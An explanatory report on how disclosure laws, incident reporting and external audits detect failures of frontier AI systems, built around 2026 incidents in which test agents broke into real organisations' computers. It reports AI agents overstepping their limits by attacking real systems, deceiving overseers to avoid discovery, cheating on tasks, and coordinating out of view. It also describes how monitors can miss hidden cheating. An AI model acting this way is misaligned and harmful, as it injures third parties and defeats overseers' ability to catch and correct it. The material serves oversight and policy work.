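# Disclosure obligations and external audit access in detecting AI failures

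## What disclosure duties and external audits are

Disclosure obligations and external audits are two ways for people outside an AI company to learn that one of its systems has failed. A disclosure obligation is a legal duty to give specified information about an AI system to the public or an authority. In an external audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against evidence or a standard. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for such audits, includes any company whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

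### Who can see a failure

Much of the evidence of a failure is stored on the developer's own machines. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), versions of Claude, the company's AI model, broke into the computers of three real organisations during internal tests, the earliest in April 2026. The models were working as agents, which means they used software tools to carry out a task on their own. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

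Neither company noticed until 23 July, when Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs. It did so because its competitor OpenAI had just disclosed a break-out by OpenAI's own models. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything either.

For up to three months, the only full record was a set of transcripts in the company's storage, which Anthropic could have read closely at any time but had not. A government authority sees what a developer sends it or what the law lets it demand. An auditor invited by the developer sees what the two have agreed on. Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts and permission to query the models. An uninvited researcher can test only the products that the company offers. That would have been useless here, because the models ran without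 the misuse filters that Anthropic fits to its public versions and believes would have blocked the behaviour, and one of the three models was a prototype that it did not plan to release. The public got the company's own account and the promise of one lightly redacted transcript.

Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Like testing, this work happens out of public view.

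### Failures, incidents and near misses

A failure is behaviour by an AI system or its safeguards that the developer did not intend and that causes or could cause harm. In the 2026 case, the open internet connection was a failure of safeguards. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, arguably failed too, because it recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking them.

An incident is an event in which a failure had effects. A near miss is an event in which a failure happened to cause no serious harm. The three break-ins were incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of other internal tests that found near misses, in which models had made use of faulty settings in the company's sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) without compromising anything outside them.

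Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have already happened. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts both harm and near harm as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares definitions and finds that most of those written for policy, including the EU's, require harm to have already happened. California's law on frontier AI is a partial exception because it makes some cases of a model deceiving its own developer reportable before any injury. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

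### Disclosure: detect, classify, report

Some disclosure is routine, not prompted by a particular failure. When a developer releases a new model, it may publish a transparency report, often called a "system card" or "model card", that describes the model's uses, tests and risks. It may also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Developers give other information privately to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the models they use internally, both publicly and privately to regulators, with details of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

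A failure that comes to light after publication needs a report of its own, and the developer has to detect the failure first. Much of that work falls to monitors, which are people or systems that inspect an AI system's actions for signs of failure. Anthropic has built one that works in real time. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Slower monitors go through stored logs afterwards. It is hard to say how much all this catches. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in live services, where there are presumably customers to complain, but an internal test has no customers to report a model's misbehavior.

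Then someone at the company must classify the event by deciding how serious it is and whether it meets the legal definition of a reportable event. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Anthropic was not applying a legal test, but another reader of the same transcripts could reasonably give more weight to the model that had identified its target as real and continued.

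If the event qualifies, the company reports it. Reporting systems vary a good deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares them along seven dimensions, including who submits and who receives reports, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does next.

A developer can disclose only what it knows. US product-safety law partly addresses this problem. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report a potentially dangerous defect within 24 hours of obtaining the relevant information, even if nobody has been hurt. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Such a rule gives companies a reason not to ignore warning signs,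 but the deadline starts only after somebody receives one, and from April to July 2026 the signs were in transcripts that nobody had read closely.

### Audit: get access, look, find, tell

In an external audit, an outsider gets access, looks for problems, and reports the results. The audit does not depend on the developer having noticed anything. The transcripts of the April break-ins existed in April, so an auditor with access to them could have found then what Anthropic found in July.

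*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in finance, health and other fields, describes an audit as a comparison of a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations. By convention, a first-party audit is done by the company itself, a second-party audit by a customer or the customer's contractor, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under EU law, uses "third-party" more narrowly, only for organisations that have no contractual relationship with the developer. This would probably rule out a review that METR carried out under an agreement with Anthropic. For frontier developers the looser meaning is more practical, because the important evidence is confidential and an outsider needs either an agreement or a legal power to see it.

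Access can range from typing questions into a public product to inspecting a model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues also list system logs, internal incident reports, board minutes and interviews with staff among the things a developer might open to auditors. The auditor tests the company's claims against this material. In their scheme, the full findings go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. At present, developers that grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

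An audit can examine only what the auditor has access to. An auditor who could query only Claude's public versions would have missed the break-ins. Even an auditor with transcripts would have needed the ones that recorded the break-ins. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and procedure. They consider it a core challenge for audits that aim at high confidence.

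A developer can also voluntarily combine disclosure with external review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report together with an independent review by METR.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

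People often use "audit" loosely for any outside look at an AI system, which hides differences that matter for detection. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The capture-the-flag exercises of 2026 were evaluations, and for months neither the company nor the outside firm that helped run them knew that the models were on the open internet. An evaluation of hacking skill measures only that skill, so finding out whether the test environment is properly sealed requires a separate check of the company's practices.

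Developers' own terminology separates third-party assessments from broader audits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry association report, lists three functions for outside assessors: to confirm the developer's evaluations, to test its safety claims by different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that it lacks. The report explicitly excludes broader auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. A mention of outside testing in a system card therefore does not mean that anyone has audited the company.

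An audit of compliance compares what a company does with a rule, which may be a law, an industry standard or the company's own safety framework. Its worth depends heavily on the rule. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deployment; an auditor could verify that and leave everyone hardly wiser. (The vocabulary is unsettled here too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits "audit" to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that covers the company's processes as well.)

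An investigation starts from a known event and tries to establish its causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a situation. In the break-ins, the false statement about internet access was a system factor because it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The live connection was a contextual factor, and mistaking a real company for part of a simulation was a cognitive error.

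To tell such causes apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack this material because they rely on voluntary submissions and developers treat much of it as sensitive. The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, may be the most useful evidence. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded malicious software to a public registry, Anthropic could explain why because it had this text. The model had written that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and had then persuaded itself that the internet was not real.

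### Where the two ideas came from

Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing. They use its term "reasonable assurance", which means a higher degree of confidence than "limited" assurance. They also want AI auditors to have an overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies.

Algorithm audits have a different origin. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces them to studies of racial discrimination. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large field tests in which people went through the process of looking for a home so that researchers could measure whether race affected their treatment. Later researchers sent employers invented résumés. In one well-known experiment with over 1,300 job advertisements, the supposedly Black applicants got markedly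 fewer replies than otherwise equal white ones. Some algorithm auditors now similarly use automated accounts that pose as users.

These testers did not need the landlord's or employer's permission, but they could observe only how they were treated, whereas an accountant can inspect a company's financial records. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries had some way of obtaining confidential information, in sharp contrast to outside scrutiny of AI. The success of those audits is therefore weak evidence for what an AI auditor could do without similar access.

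AI developers already used model cards to disclose information about their models, and the idea of a duty to report came from product safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites the tobacco industry as a warning. The industry's own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, while its public statements stressed uncertainty. The first US rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The report does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. It concludes that transparency is necessary but insufficient, because a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommends pairing disclosure with independent verification.

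## Why a failure must be detected before it can be repaired

Disclosure and audits can reveal a failure, but someone still has to repair it. That requires noticing the failure, working out which system and company it came from, finding the cause, changing something, and checking that the change worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company went through these steps after the break-ins and reports fairly openly where they went badly.

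### Detection

Anthropic's July search of old test runs missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. The transcript that recorded it was in a batch that the search had left out. Staff came across this batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review.

The model had accidentally made its target machine unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to abandon the task, but a faulty setting in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. It also found a route to the internet, broke into an outsider's machine, collected login credentials and read one person's personal information. The eight attempts to give up were a fairly clear sign that something was wrong with the test, but nobody noticed the incident for about seven months.

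The January test ran in the same outside firm's environment as the other three cases, and the model escaped by the same route as one of the later models. If anyone had noticed the escape in January, Anthropic could have closed that route before the incidents that began in April.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer came from the same family of models as the ones under investigation.

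### Failures kept private and failures nobody has noticed

A developer may know about a failure and say nothing, or it may not know. The two situations look the same to the public. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), an evolutionary biologist's paper on how developers correct their models, mentions a case in which the developer knew. OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki forum to leave messages for one another, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks by the time the press found out. In Anthropic's January incident, the developer did not know about the failure.

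A company can repair a failure it keeps private, but nobody outside can check the repair, and other developers do not learn that they should look for the same fault. Anthropic started its own search only because OpenAI had disclosed its failure publicly. A legal duty to report is meant to make companies disclose the failures they know about. If nobody has noticed a failure, someone inside or outside the company has to look for it first.

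### METR's record of 44 incidents

Both gaps affect the most detailed public list of such failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

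Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of those models. Another 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies knew about the remaining two and shared them anonymously, so the public cannot trace them to a developer.

METR graded each of the 44 incidents for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid discovery. The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it.

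This conclusion covers only incidents that somebody caught. An agent that had disabled its monitor would have been much less likely to appear on the list. METR likewise says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The 44 cases also do not show how often models fail. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

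### Attribution

Sometimes people notice an AI agent's behaviour but can't tell whose agent it is. Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, collects cases of agent activity on the public internet on its web page *Incident Investigations*. One post from October 2026 describes what may be an agent searching historical newspapers across five archives, and lists the model and operator as unknown. Another post from the same day names models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify the source of the behaviour, but they can't count on being able to.

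Developers can have the same trouble with their own systems. Hochberg notes that OpenAI recognised its agents as the intruders at the AI company Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" inside the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. Such an account could show the company that somebody had got in, but not who. The company can then secure its system, but the developer doesn't know that its model was responsible and goes on running the model.

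### Finding the cause

A developer that knows its model did something harmful still has to find out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", warns against concluding from a bad action alone that a model knowingly defied its developer. The post notes that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, but on its own it is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

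Rerunning the models changed the diagnosis. Staff restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, altered one piece of the evidence it could see, and checked whether it acted differently. They did this with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognised as real.

| Change to the transcript | Only read data from the real system | Altered, scanned or tried to bypass its security | Total |
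| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Added a registration record showing an established business | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Added an instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but telling it that it had no permission made a large difference. The model had apparently treated anything it could reach from the exercise as a permitted target, so training it to recognise real companies would not have addressed the cause.

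Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded malicious software to a public registry, behaved differently in these tests. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

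The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. During one of its tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into software maintained by a real person uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model again in simulated copies of that test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies, so something specific to Anthropic is unlikely to be the only cause.

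METR wants root-cause investigations to become normal after serious incidents, with independent researchers leading them or at least reviewing them in depth. It set out the idea in a July 2026 post on how outsiders could investigate. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, METR thinks investigators need to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run every model involved. Unless they run the models, they cannot tell whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, or whether the model would have done something worse in slightly different ones.

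METR also argues that a model's behaviour may come from training runs that rewarded it, which a transcript of the incident will not show. Investigators would use automated classifiers to count how often similar behaviour occurred in the training data. Better still, they could run ablation tests, training a model without part of the data to see whether it behaves differently. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

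Anthropic's experience strongly supports re-running models. The case for searching training data is plausible, but the results so far are weaker. Anthropic searched training data going back to its Claude 4 models and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it.

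### The fix and the first checks

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, set new requirements for outside partners and added monitors. It has also compared newer models with Mythos 5 in a simulated exercise where the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

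This looks like a partial repair, but it is hard to say how partial, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but a new set that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as if nothing real was at stake. Without this test, the company could have wrongly believed that these monitors would detect the kind of incident that worried it most.

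Outsiders cannot always examine the repair. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents acted in the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's planned remedies were outside its scope, according to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026). METR reports that two months later, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

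### Why fewer alarms can mislead

Hochberg argues that when a developer corrects a failure through training, checking whether the alarms stop can be a misleading test of the fix.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many behaviours, and training adjusts it to repeat those that earn a reward. If a monitor catches the model cheating on a task, the developer can withhold the reward, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns the full reward. Training may then teach the model to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor does not catch, and the monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases.

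Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when each happens. Suppose a task has no honest solution, success earns 1, and giving up earns 0. If the monitor catches, for illustration, 80% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, then open cheating earns 0.2 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.9, before subtracting the effort each takes. Hidden cheating does better unless the extra effort of hiding outweighs the 0.7 difference. Giving up is the best choice only if the monitor makes both kinds of cheating unprofitable. If cheating and hiding both take little effort, the monitor must catch nearly all hidden cheating to do this.

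The result is different for tasks where the model estimates a high chance of success. Honest work can then earn a higher reward than hidden cheating, and the penalty works as the developer intended. The danger is greatest when the model estimates that it is likely to fail.

Other corrections avoid the problem, at least in theory. A developer can repair the flawed task so that cheating earns nothing, whether or not anyone detects it. It can also reward a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and check some of those reports. OpenAI doesn't change the rewards on training samples that its misalignment monitors flag because, it says, doing so risks selecting for hidden misbehaviour.

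### Comparing two monitors

Hochberg proposes a check for cases where a developer has used a penalty. It requires an independent monitor that the developer has used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it. Both monitors examine the same episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), and the developer compares the shares that they flag. The expected difference is

(d′ − d) × k

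where d′ is the independent monitor's chance of catching a hidden failure, d is the training monitor's chance, and k is the share of episodes that contain one.

Suppose d′ is 0.6, d is 0.1 and k is 10%. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 contain hidden failures. The independent monitor flags 60 of them and the training monitor flags 10. The difference is 50 episodes, or 5 percentage points. If the correction had removed the failures, k and the expected difference would both be zero.

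The calculation assumes that the two monitors are equally good at catching open failures and that neither raises false alarms. A developer would have to check both assumptions on cases where it already knew the answer. If the independent monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless episodes and the training monitor flagged none, the same 5-point gap would appear even if no failures were hidden. The developer also can't calculate k from the gap without knowing d′ and d. A 5-point gap could also mean that half of all episodes contain hidden failures and that the independent monitor is only slightly better than the training monitor at catching them.

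A difference of zero is even harder to interpret. Two monitors with the same blind spot will miss the same failures and show no difference, so Hochberg wants the independent monitor to use different evidence or methods. A model that detects when it is being checked could also invalidate the comparison. Even a real difference does not prove that the correction caused the hidden failures, because they can arise without any penalty.

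This is all theory, and nobody has shown that the payoff conditions apply to the training of large language models. Hochberg did examine 266 real training runs that an earlier study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, had made public. That study rewarded fairly small language models for writing code that passed a visible test, while holding back other tests. It also penalised the models according to a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

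A low probe score was not enough to show a developer that the code worked. The score was low in 119 of the runs, but in 75 of those, the model's pass rate was more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. A second version of the score excluded many of these runs, yet 33 of the 67 that remained had gaps of that size.

The same data do not support the idea that stronger penalties make things worse. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 comparable runs with no penalty (about 72%), 46 of 86 at the lowest penalty level, 31 of 90 at the middle level and 13 of 90 at the highest (about 14%). These runs do not directly test Hochberg's argument, because the researchers applied the penalty throughout training and not in response to a failure they had found. They do suggest that a developer should not give up penalties on the basis of the theory.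 The case for an independent check is stronger, and Hochberg would have developers report its result to an independent body.

### Safeguards that do not depend on detection

Some safeguards, most clearly isolation, reduce the harm from failures that nobody has found. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, whatever was wrong with the models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

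Limits on use can work the same way. Claude Fable 5's misuse filters would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, without anyone needing to know about biased reasoning. Isolation and filters also leave the model unchanged, so by themselves they do not create the training pressure that worries Hochberg.

Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before many, limits how many people an unknown failure can affect and helps detect it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of the model. The most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, while Anthropic was monitoring that wider use. Without monitoring, the small first stage would have delayed the wider risk, but Anthropic would have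 learned little about it.

People can be protected from a failure before anyone detects it. For tests of hacking ability, a properly sealed network may well do more good than any amount of research into a model's reasoning. But sealing the network does not repair the model. A reckless model remains reckless, and the danger returns as soon as someone connects it to something else.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be isolated, but the isolation was faulty from at least January to July. An auditor can check for this kind of failure by trying to reach the internet from inside the test network, which is much easier than finding out why a model ignored the evidence in front of it.

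## What the law makes developers disclose

California and the EU already require frontier developers to disclose information about their models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will apply from January 2027. The laws require developers to publish standing documents about how they manage risk, report certain incidents to an authority by a deadline, and send the authority confidential information about the models they use internally. California and Illinois also protect employees who report problems. Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer noticing a failure and deciding that the law covers it.

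### Which companies and which risks

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

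The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. New York first defined large developers by computing power. An amendment replaced this definition with the revenue test, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's AI Act has a wider reach because it has no revenue test and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

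The state laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
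- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice is therefore outside these laws, however many of them it harms.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, incident reporting probably starts in 2027, but the section on it has no start date of its own. Large developers there must register with the state from January 2027 and publish a safety framework from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the Act as a whole. Another firm, Cooley, gives 1 January 2028, which can't be right for registration.

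### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

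Under California's SB 53, developers choose their own rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators the month the bill became law, notes that the bill sets no particular standards. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Once a large developer has published its framework, though, failing to follow it violates the law.

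A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report can contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

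These documents can reveal a failure that the developer found before release and chose to describe. They also let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. They are much less useful for failures in unreleased models, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Giving the model to an outside firm for evaluation does not count. The prototype that took part in Anthropic's 2026 break-ins would not have needed a report.

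Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that wrongly describes its test environment as sealed has probably not broken any rule if it honestly and reasonably believed that it was.

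In the EU, more of this material goes to the regulator than to the public. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice. Those that follow it send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. In California, by contrast, the state sees the same published versions of the framework and transparency reports as the public.

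### What counts as a reportable incident

The three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
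- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All but the last require harm to have already happened. If a criminal group steals a model's weights and has not yet hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft under these laws. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys a company's records, the developer does not have to report that either, unless someone is injured or the damage is catastrophic.

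The deception clause is the only one that covers near misses, and it is hard to satisfy. It doesn't cover an agent that openly uses an internet connection someone left on by mistake, because the agent has deceived nobody. If an agent does deceive its developer, the developer still has to judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. More than half of the 44 incidents METR listed involved deception, but METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every one. A developer could use that conclusion to argue that few, if any, were reportable.

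Legislators deliberately narrowed California's definition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to address opponents' concerns limited some categories to events that result in harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. An agency that receives thousands of minor reports may miss the important one, but under a narrow definition it loses the warnings that come from failures that happened to do no damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to toughen it.

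The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also requires harm, but it covers more kinds: death and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. A developer that follows the code may therefore have to tell EU regulators about a theft that California law does not require it to report to the state.

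| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts in stages from January 2027 | Yes |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to include those over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
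| Reportable incident | Specified events that cause injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or grounds for reasonable belief | 72 hours from grounds for reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
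| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

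The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as large, California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty sections of all three state laws mention only large developers.

### When the clock starts

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but SB 53 does not define discovery. The 15 days could start when an employee learns what happened, or when the company concludes that it meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

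New York's law leaves little doubt about when the reporting deadline starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it decides that one has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company in either state cannot delay the deadline by putting off its decision about whether an incident occurred.

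Suppose a monitor flags a transcript on 1 March. An engineer reads it on 3 March and sees clear evidence of a critical safety incident, and the company's lawyers confirm this on 20 March. The report is due in New York on 6 March. In California, it is due on 18 March if the engineer's reading counts as discovery, or on 4 April if the lawyers' confirmation does.

If the engineer never opens the transcript, the company can argue that it has not learned anything and that no deadline has begun in either state. The US product-safety regulator presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, but the state laws have no equivalent rule. A company that reads its logs carefully therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that does not. The only check on this is the safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents. If a company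 promises in its framework to review its logs and fails to, it has violated the framework, even if it never learned of an incident.

### What happens to an incident report

The report can be very short. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The laws do not require the developer to attach logs, transcripts or an analysis of the cause, though an investigator would need at least some of these.

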